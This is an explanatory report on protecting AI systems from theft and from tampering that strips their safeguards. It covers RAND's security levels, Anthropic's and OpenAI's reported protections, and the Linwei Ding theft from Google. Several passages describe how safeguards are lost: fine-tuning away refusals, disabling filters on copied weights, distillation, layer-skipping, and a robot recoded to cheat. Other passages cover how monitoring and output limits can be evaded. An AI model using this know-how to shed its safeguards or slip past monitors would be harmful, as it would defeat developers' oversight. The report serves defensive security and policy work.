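# Preventing unauthorised copying, modification and rebuilding of AI systems that would remove their safeguards

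## What can be copied, changed or rebuilt, and how that removes safeguards

Developers of AI systems build in safeguards against harmful use. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and surround it with filters, standing instructions, monitoring and permission checks. These safeguards all depend on the developer, or someone with similar aims, running the system. Someone else may copy the system onto their own machines, change it, or build another from what they have learned about it, and end up with most of its abilities and few of its safeguards. Blocking all access would prevent much of this, but hundreds or thousands of engineers, customers and partners have to work with the system every day.

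### A helpful robot with one line changed

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, staged a version of the shell game, the street con in which a player bets on which cup hides the ball. They used two humanoid robots, and two marked spots on the floor in place of cups. One robot stood in for a human player who did not know which spot was correct. The other robot, her assistant, had this information. About once a second, the assistant's software evaluated five options: do nothing, walk to either spot, or point to either spot. It predicted where each option would leave both robots, scored the outcomes and picked the best.

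The preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), gives the scoring rule. For each robot, the software computes 1/(1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))), where *d* is the predicted final distance from the wrong spot. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong spot and above 0.9 half a metre away. One line of code then determines which robot's score counts.

| What the assistant maximises | Player heads for the correct spot | Player heads for the wrong spot |
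|---|---|---|
| The player's value (helpful) | Does nothing | Waves and points to the correct spot |
| Its own value (competitive) | Walks to the correct spot and blocks her | Walks to the correct spot and lets her lose |
| The player's value with a minus sign (aggressive) | Points to the wrong spot, and she switches | Does nothing |

The paper shows three runs of each case, with a "human" programmed to follow the assistant's pointing, so it is a demonstration that gives little evidence of how real people would respond. Vanderelst and Winfield themselves called the result "hardly surprising". To help a player or to cheat her, the assistant must predict what she will do and keep a record of what she wants, and the edit left both functions intact.

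They were more worried about who might make the edit. A manufacturer could slip in behaviour that exploits customers, and a user or support engineer could choose bad settings. They thought the worst case was a hacker reaching a whole fleet of driverless cars, and a short list of explicit ethical rules would give that hacker a small target. They considered encrypting the rules, or having the robot confirm them with a secure server. In the preprint, a failed check shuts the robot down. In the published version, the robot carries on without its ethical rules, so it is only as safe as its underlying control system. Neither measure would stop an attacker who steals the keys. Winfield wrote in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* that he had earlier thought the benefits of such robots outweighed the risks, but was no longer sure.

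### The parts of a present-day system

A chatbot or coding assistant has several parts that people can obtain or alter separately. Each part carries different safeguards, so nobody could remove them all by negating a single line of code.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. They contain both its abilities and its trained refusals. Anyone who has a copy of the weights, and computers powerful enough to run the model, can use it without anyone's permission and can train it further.

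Source code includes the programs that train the model, run it and connect it to other software. In an assistant that can edit files or send messages, this code may contain the permission checks, such as a rule that the user must approve a deletion. Someone who obtains the code can look for gaps in those checks, or delete them and run the altered version with any model they have access to.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make a model better or cheaper to build. They carry no safeguards, since a cheaper way to train a model works equally well for a model that refuses no requests. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. Some of these insights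 are compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. It is easy to change and takes effect without retraining, which makes it useful for fixing problems. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that, in tests, the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the prompt in its own chat application while it worked on a fix in training. The problem remains for anyone who runs the same weights without the updated prompt. A person who can edit the prompt can also change the product's behaviour for all its users at once.

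Filters, usually smaller models called classifiers, check requests or answers and block or divert the dangerous ones. A person who controls the software that calls the filters can switch them off without changing the main model.

Finally, the hardware can help protect the other parts from people with access to the machine. Chips can store encryption keys and block software that lacks a valid signature from starting. Someone who has physical possession of the hardware can try to extract the keys, read the weights from memory or start an altered program.

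### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Much can depend on the parts of an AI system outside its weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different software around them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about a topic such as cyberattacks, Anthropic's chat applications pass it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the same arrangement. In Anthropic's cyber tests, Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as exploit development.

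If someone copied the weights of Fable 5 and ran them elsewhere, the copy would not include the classifiers, rerouting or logs, which are separate programs on Anthropic's servers. Without having to defeat these safeguards, the thief would have a model at least as unrestricted as Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological work. Publishing filters alongside a model does not help much either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that those filters are trivial to disable for a user who has the weights.

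Trained refusals, by contrast, are part of the model's weights, so a copied model will still decline many requests on its new owner's machine. But the new owner can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, so that it answers requests it used to refuse. According to Casper and colleagues, developers around the world have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models (models whose weights anyone can download) specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes sometimes weakens safeguards too. They also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, tamper-resistant training can make removal harder but cannot rule it out.

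A developer also cannot repair or withdraw copies of a model that other people hold. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights people download more than three million times a month. This is the main safety argument for offering a model only through an API, an interface that carries requests to the developer's servers. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI making that case in October 2023, saying that outsiders would use its most capable models through the API while the weights and source code stayed under control. Microsoft was an exception and received weights as OpenAI's technology partner.

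### Copying, modifying and rebuilding

There are three routes by which a system can lose its safeguards, and they call for different defences.

Copying means taking parts of an AI system unchanged. Someone who copies only the weights gets the model without the surrounding system, including its checks. A copy of the source code reveals how those checks are designed but doesn't include the model. With copying, defenders can at least identify the files at risk and list the people and machines that can access them.

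Modification changes part of a system, either in a copy or in the original. An employee with the right permissions can edit a system prompt or turn off a filter on the live product. Customers can sometimes modify a model without having a copy of it, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the developer's computers adjust the weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the experiments in which researchers removed safeguards used such services.

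Rebuilding a system requires none of its files. A competitor may learn the algorithmic insights from a former employee, or collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, a method called distillation. The new system then has whatever safeguards its builder chooses to add. Anthropic says other developers may not have "commensurate safeguards", and gives this as a reason for its classifiers against distillation and against requests for help in building frontier models. The worry is reasonable, though the restrictions also protect Anthropic's market. Copying can also help with rebuilding, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that stolen weights reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

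Jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model answers despite its training, does not involve copying, changing or rebuilding the system. The weights, code and filters stay as they were, and the developer can still see it happening and respond. But it shows that safeguards can be weak even before anyone copies the system. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half of the time.

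### Safeguards lost by accident

Some people remove safeguards without meaning to. To run a model on a phone or in a car, engineers often cut it down, for example by skipping some of its layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects models that take both pictures and text. They paired harmful questions with harmless pictures and took the output of the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, from an earlier layer than the one used in training. The rest of the model stayed the same. It could still use these unfamiliar numbers to write coherent answers, but its safety training had never covered them, and it often answered questions that it would otherwise have refused.

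For a model called LLaVA-1.5, harmful answers averaged between 51 and 65 per cent across three sets of test questions. With mild trimming, where the researchers stopped within the last eight layers, the model still scored about 74 per cent on ordinary questions about pictures, compared with 25 per cent when they stopped within the first eight. But about half of the mildly trimmed model's answers to the harmful questions were harmful. A manufacturer could easily ship such a model without noticing anything wrong.

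The team then retrained the language part of LLaVA-1.5 on outputs from the earlier layers. The average share of harmful answers fell to between 10 and 42 per cent, depending on the test set, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. In the university's own account, *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring*, Bernstein (2025) writes that the retrained model "reliably refused" dangerous questions, which overstates these results. The experiments used research models, and it remains unclear how often the products people carry have the same fault.

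### Who might act, and without whose permission

Copying, changing or rebuilding an AI system is unauthorised when the party entitled to allow it has not done so. That party is usually the developer, which sets the limits in employment contracts, access rules, licences and terms of service. Permission can be narrow. An engineer may be allowed to edit the training code at work but not to take it home, and a customer may ask Claude millions of questions even though Anthropic's terms bar them from using it to develop a competing model. The definition is harder to apply to published weights, because their developer invites everyone to modify them. Removing the safeguards may then breach a licence that nobody can enforce, or may not breach any terms.

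Employees and contractors are the hardest group to guard against because they need real access to do their jobs. Specialists whom RAND consulted about algorithmic insights rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in staffing and procedure as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. Many leaks through people involve no ill will, as when a researcher says too much at a conference or over dinner. Customers have legitimate but more limited access, which they can abuse through fine-tuning services or by collecting the model's answers. Competitors may pose as customers or hire people who know the techniques.

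Criminals and states are more likely to target the weights directly. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security firm Irregular, summarises an earlier RAND study that the firm's chief executive co-wrote. The study ranks attackers from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations and sets out five corresponding security levels. Device owners pose a different problem, because the owner of a car or a robot may have every right to open it up and has unlimited time alone with the hardware.

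### An early argument over open and closed development

People disputed whether secrecy makes AI safer long before there were valuable weights to steal. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) asked whether a small, select group should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, or whether the work should be public. They were building an open-source system themselves and leaned towards openness. Their best argument was that a closed group offers no reliable protection, because outsiders can seize its work, its leaders can be subverted, a member can defect for money or power, and far fewer critics see its mistakes. The best argument against openness, which they acknowledged, was that a malevolent group could develop the public code into something destructive. They took some comfort from the fact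 that terrorist groups had made little use of published dangerous knowledge, apparently because their members lacked the engineering skill. That fact is less reassuring now, because a person needs very little skill to download a model that someone else has already modified, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

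## Protecting model weights from theft: the RAND security levels at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developing a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). A thief who copies the model's weights gets the result of that spending without the developer's filters and logs. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security against such theft. Companies, officials and journalists now use these levels to describe how well a developer protects its models.

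Weights are easier to guard than much of what an AI company knows. An engineer can remember a model's architecture, or basic design, after leaving the company. RAND's later study of algorithmic insights found that they are also harder to protect, because so many people know parts of them. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read them, since testers and customers need only the model's answers. The higher RAND levels make use of this difference between using a model and being able to copy it.

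### How RAND arrived at five levels

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts for the study. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The others included government security specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

From the interviews and published cases, the team listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights. They included a method if someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. Some of the methods take few resources. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and the breach of the password manager LastPass started with a media program on an employee's personal computer, which the employee had not updated even though an update had been available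 for more than two years. The most demanding methods include armed break-ins and military takeovers.

The experts then estimated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic protections. For bribing an employee or persuading one to cooperate, they gave the two weakest classes a chance of up to 20 per cent, the most capable criminal groups 60 to 80 per cent, and the most capable states more than 80 per cent. These numbers are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about espionage, physical intrusion and what leading states can do.

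RAND defines each security level by the class of attacker it should stop. Each level also includes everything required by the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor login, basic encryption, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, stronger encryption, physical login keys, security tests by outsiders |
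| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few central copies, interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, constant monitoring |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation or special tamper-proof devices, armed guards, nobody working alone |

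SL2 mostly requires familiar security measures, applied thoroughly. A company at this level encrypts the weights, keeps the keys in a dedicated management system, and bans copies on laptops. But the whole relevant development team may have access, and researchers may copy the weights between internal servers as long as each copy meets the same rules. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

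### Using the weights without reading them

At SL3 a company has to assume that an attacker may be an employee or someone using an employee's account. It keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, such as one for training and one for serving customers, on machines that do nothing else. Employees can't make further copies for their own convenience.

They also can no longer open the weights as a file. RAND offers three ways for them to keep working, which a company can combine.

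One is a narrow set of functions that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, a person sends text and receives text. For some kinds of fine-tuning, a researcher could use two functions: the first returns the results of the model's final layer for a given input, and the second takes the training corrections for that layer and carries them back through the model to the input. The checks have to be strict because functions that look harmless can reveal the weights. If an engineer can look up a single weight by its number, a short program can repeat the request until it has them all. RAND gives the same warning about letting an engineer supply any formula for scoring the model's errors, because a cleverly chosen formula can reveal the weights through the scores.

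For research that needs more freedom, RAND's second option lets authorised staff run any code on a server that accepts uploads freely but sends out very little data, for example 400 kilobytes an hour. A researcher could run a large experiment there and download a summary of the results.

For work that needs the most flexible access to the weights, RAND suggests a computer with no network connection, in a room where guards stop anyone from carrying electronic devices in or out. Researchers can inspect every weight, but they can take out only what they remember or write down. This is expensive and hard to extend to a large staff.

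All three options disrupt existing work. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, gives its users full access to the weights and so fails the SL3 test. A company would have to rebuild those tools or move the people who use them into an isolated room.

RAND suggests letting no more than 100 people run their own code under an output limit, 50 access the isolated room, and 20 make copies of the weights. Everyone else would use the narrow functions. The experts disagreed sharply about these numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Better interfaces reduce the conflict, because a thousand engineers who can only ask a model questions add much less risk than a thousand who can download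 it.

SL3 also limits what individuals can do alone. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each full copy of the weights before it is set up in a new data centre. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and the company must ensure that nobody can bypass this rule by editing the files directly. Security staff review sensitive actions before they happen, and permissions expire unless someone renews them.

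Monitoring is meant to catch what these rules miss. Security staff read samples of the traffic to and from the weights, and software looks for sudden increases in outgoing data, unusually long connections and answers that no human could read. The software also adds up activity across many short sessions and accounts, because a careful thief would spread the work out. The company regularly compares its security software with a protected reference copy to detect tampering. RAND also lists decoys, such as a fake set of weights that triggers an alarm when someone opens it, but says that many experts consider them ineffective.

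RAND also recommends extensive screening every six months for staff with access to the weights, and a simple way to report worrying behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking protected information. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed something wrong before the arrest.

To test these defences, RAND recommends that a company hire an elite outside team, show it the system's design and code, and give it an employee's login. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, and the testers must attack each layer as if the other had already failed. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 requires eight.

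The 2024 study left companies to adapt these measures for themselves. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, lists 262 controls for reaching that level, adapted from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue that many security teams already use. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND thinks a company can put them in place step by step within six to twelve months. If that estimate is right, a large AI developer that still hasn't reached SL3 in late 2027 will have chosen not to spend the money or accept the inconvenience.

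### Slowing a theft down

At SL4 a company can no longer rely on software to protect the most critical points, because state hackers probably know of flaws that nobody else has found. It keeps the weights on machines physically separate from its other systems. All traffic passes through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs, and the chips that run the model should shield the weights even during use, a technique called confidential computing. Staff remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines. Changes to the code that controls access wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker with several stolen accounts cannot propose and approve one overnight.

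SL4 also physically limits how much data can leave, for example through cables that carry only a small amount. If a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). If the connection to the outside world can carry at most 5 GB a day, even a thief who controls every computer inside would need 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 days to copy out all the weights, which gives the defenders time to notice.

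But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. A model often works nearly as well when each parameter is stored in half a byte, which halves the copying time to 100 days. Many large models also consist of separate parts called experts and use only some of them for each word, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore tells companies to assume that the useful content is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory. The table applies this to the 5 GB example and to the limits RAND suggests.

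| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy all of a 1 TB model | Time to copy a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative limit of 5 GB a day | 200 days | 20 days |
| SL3, one researcher with a quota of 1 GB a month | About 83 years | About 8 years |
| SL3, fifty researchers with that quota | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4, 5 per cent of the model's size a year | 20 years | 2 years |

The 5 GB limit would fall far short of SL4. RAND's SL3 figures are also hard to reconcile. RAND proposes that the server for researchers' own code release less than 1 per cent of the model's size each year, yet fifty people with the suggested quota could together take out 60 per cent of a 1 TB model. Although the quota protects well against one dishonest researcher, it would do little to stop an intruder who had taken over all fifty accounts.

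A limit on outgoing data doesn't stop a thief who physically removes the disks or an executive who approves a copy for the wrong people. An intruder can also use the model inside the network without its filters. Secrets much smaller than the weights, such as a training technique or an encryption key, can be sent out in moments despite the limit. Distillation doesn't require the weights at all. The smaller a dangerous model is, the less protection the limit gives, and RAND acknowledges that the method may become untenable if small models gain abilities that only large ones have today.

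The limit can also get in the way of legitimate use. Five per cent of a terabyte per year is about 137 megabytes a day, enough for roughly 76,000 answers of 300 words at six bytes per English word. A popular chatbot sends out far more, so its developer would need many separate installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. But an intruder who got into a hundred installations could take a different hundredth of the weights from each, which would cut the 20 years in the table to about ten weeks. The experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some told RAND that it was incredibly useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it both ineffective and very harmful to that work.

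### Isolation against the most capable states

SL5 is meant to withstand the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. RAND offers two ways to store the weights. One is to keep them on a network with no outside connection, where several people review any data that leaves and the total leaving stays below 50 GB a month. The other is to build a sealed device that holds the weights, answers questions and allows limited fine-tuning, but has no function for releasing the weights. Banks and internet authorities use similar devices, called hardware security modules, to guard small secret keys. RAND knew of no such device for a large AI model, and it left open how thousands of these devices would share weights or how to stop someone from working out the weights from a very large number of answers. In 2024, RAND concluded that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible".

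*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard for SL5, came out in March 2026. It concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, skills years ahead of public knowledge and up to $1 billion to spend. Their organisation, the SL5 Task Force, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, but this does not mean that they endorse the draft.

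Under the draft, a company would do all work on its most dangerous models on a network cut off from the internet. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves" within that network. Each enclave would occupy a single building, run only software that the company has tested and signed, and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Most researchers would work outside the enclaves and send in requests. To reduce outgoing data, the model could discard its intermediate reasoning before returning an answer, or write an experiment plan for weaker models outside to carry out.

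This arrangement conflicts with developers' growing desire to train large models across several data centres, which have to exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft, any transfer above the limit would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a company might synchronise some kinds of training once a day this way, but they concede that training across distant sites may be infeasible.

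They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. The draft grades employees by how much they can access and requires two people to be present in the most sensitive areas, but a company cannot run government security clearances. Available chips also fall short, partly because their makers do not claim to protect them against physical attack. According to the research training programme MATS, Thiergart's team is now working with frontier AI companies to build mock SL5 data centres. These should provide better evidence than the draft can about how much work gets done under these rules.

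### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls for its weights. These included requiring two people to approve access and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, both of which RAND had recommended. Anthropic aimed the controls mainly at capable non-state attackers.

In an August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged the remaining gap. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, it wrote that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. It said it was investing in stronger safeguards and that, in its view, no leading AI developer had yet reached the required level.

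On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah, relying on Reuters, attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter and added that Reuters could not verify it. The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who has examined how both companies handle security and used to work for the National Security Council at the White House. She said that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state such as China.

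It is hard to know how reliable the rating is, because neither Gupta nor Daily Sabah reports who made the assessments, whether the assessors had access to the companies' internal systems, or which list of SL3 measures they used. Outsiders can learn something from published policies and conversations with staff, but they can't use these to check whether an engineer is able to bypass the approval rule. RAND's own tests for SL3 depend on access to code and employee accounts. On the day of the report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems to assess their models and safety measures, and security assessors would need the same access.

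Even so, the rating is believable for Anthropic, because the company itself had written in August that it could not stop sophisticated insiders. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic probably has not met all of it. Gupta takes the rating to mean that current protections can deter cybercriminals and other non-government attackers. That is too generous if either company is below SL3, because protections that fall short of that level may not stop the attackers RAND designed it to stop.

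Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. Daily Sabah reports that neither company immediately answered Reuters, and Gupta includes no reply from OpenAI. There is less evidence about OpenAI, and it comes mainly from the anonymous sources and Rosen's opinion.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND had thanked for her help with the 2024 study, told the Financial Times that the companies "could do a lot more" and that the law should require them to. Rosen stressed that the companies would also need government help, including secret threat assessments and specialised expertise.

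The reports came in the same week that the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. A model that can help break codes is a more valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. It could also weaken some of the protections around its own weights, because every RAND level relies on encryption.

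### Can a model be open to the public and closed to states?

RAND's experts disagreed more about this than about anything at the lower levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3 was sufficient against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND took a middle position, writing that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice, but that new hardware might make it possible.

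People disagree partly because they have different models in mind. Thiergart and colleagues design their network for a company that uses its best models internally, above all to automate its own AI research, which they expect to become worth more than sales to customers. The public cannot reach any part of this network. A company could isolate an internal model like this with methods that governments already use for secret information. The costs would be high and the staffing problem would remain, but nothing in the draft suggests that the task is impossible.

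A public model is harder to protect because it has to run in many data centres that constantly receive messages from strangers. RAND warns that a single less secure copy can undo the protection of all the others. This matters for Anthropic because its public Fable 5 and its restricted Mythos 5 share the same weights. Isolating Mythos 5 would achieve little as long as ordinary data centres held those weights to run Fable 5. To benefit from isolation, a developer would have to sell a weaker model with different weights, or wait for the sealed devices that RAND described.

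Supporters of SL5 mostly argue for developing the ability to reach it, without saying when a company should do so. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would give the United States the option of protecting AI systems against the most capable states if that became strategically important. The Institute for Progress, which published the proposal, notes that a leading AI company can have billions of lines of code to secure. The strongest reason for starting early is that chips and buildings take years to build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the present course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

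The main argument against stronger protection is that it slows development. Rosen, who supports it, accepts that cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting employees' access could slow work on AI models. A company that does this alone falls behind competitors that do not, and it works under these restrictions every day to prevent a theft that may never happen. On present evidence, SL3 is a reasonable requirement for any frontier developer. Isolation makes sense for unreleased models that could do great damage if stolen, but nobody has yet shown how to protect a mass-market model from a leading state.

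The public doesn't know how often people try to steal model weights, which makes it harder to judge how much protection is worth paying for. In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, wrote to AI companies to ask what attempts they knew of. Even complete answers would undercount the attempts. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, and most such intruders go undetected for years.

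## Engineers with access: the theft from Google and OpenAI's shared codebase

A company can keep its weights behind a narrow interface so that most employees can use the model without being able to copy it, but its engineers need to see chip designs, training methods and one another's code to do their jobs. Much of this would help an outsider build a similar system with fewer safeguards. Google limited access to its designs and logged what employees did with them, yet one of its engineers copied them for nearly a year. At OpenAI, anyone with access to the main codebase could read about many of the company's projects, though it has since begun to restrict access to sensitive work.

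### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), his duties included helping graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI companies rely on, run efficiently. Google therefore let him read confidential material about the hardware, the software that manages it, and the models and applications that run on it. He copied such material to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

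According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the stolen trade secrets included designs for Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it develops itself, and for its GPU systems and a custom network card. Ding also took details of the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights. The first indictment cited more than 500 files. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence of more than 2,000 stolen pages containing trade secrets. The Wire China reports that they alleged 105 secrets in over 1,200 documents, which totalled more than 14,000 pages.

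Plans for a data centre matter to safety because they help someone else train large models with whatever safeguards that person chooses. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A document he circulated at his start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". When prosecutors announced the verdict, they did not claim that anyone had built the supercomputer.

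### The controls and the uploads that nobody noticed

Google had guards and cameras, and its badge system restricted some floors to certain employees. Its network identified every device, and staff needed a second proof of identity to log in. Software monitored certain transfers of data out of the network, and Google logged employees' uploads to cloud storage. A database combined badge and login records, and an alert would be triggered if someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account was active in another. Google also restricted network access for employees travelling to China and limited the most sensitive documents to people whose work related to them.

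Ding got past several of these controls without advanced hacking. He changed the form of the material before uploading it, and prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at the office entrance so that he appeared to be at work.

The limits on access did not stop him because he was one of the people with access. Google could perhaps have set narrower limits. The indictment mentions his work on GPUs, but two of its four counts concern designs for TPUs. If he did not need those designs for his job, a narrower rule would have kept them from him. But an engineer who writes software for several kinds of chip may well need to read about all of them, and a company that withholds designs the engineer needs will slow that engineer down.

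On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies. He did not mention the hundreds of files he had uploaded earlier, and Google did not find them. Within a week he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

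Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made 19 months before. Investigators also discovered the badge trick by watching recordings from the entrance. The FBI searched for evidence on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

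Google's spokesman told CBS News that the company had "strict safeguards" and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement (*U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google*). Google did act quickly once it understood what had happened, but its records had contained the evidence since May 2022, and even after Ding's interview nobody used them to check his story. According to prosecutors, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after signing the statement. A search of his transfer history on 8 December would probably have exposed the earlier uploads in time to prevent that download.

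### A conviction, and a sentence of just under a year

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that they had not shown this and threw out the espionage counts, but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

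Each of those counts carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria gave Ding 12 months minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

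Both sides are appealing. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department wants the espionage verdict reinstated, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is contesting his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, a Chinese start-up programme called MiraclePlus, and three linked firms. It said MiraclePlus had financed Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denied this, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

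Punishment came too late to protect the designs, and it may not deter others much. A Chinese company had offered Ding about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock, to become its chief technology officer. An engineer with a similar offer might accept the risk of a year in prison, so a company has to rely mainly on preventing theft or noticing it early.

### OpenAI's shared codebase

Reuters spoke to five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices for an investigation that The Indian Express published in November 2026. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, called a monorepo. Anyone with access to it could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a workplace messaging service.

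Many software companies use a monorepo, a single code repository shared across teams, because it makes collaboration easy. Engineers can see how another team solved a problem, reuse the solution, and fix shared code for everyone at once. But a monorepo also lets a thief reach almost everything in it through one employee's account.

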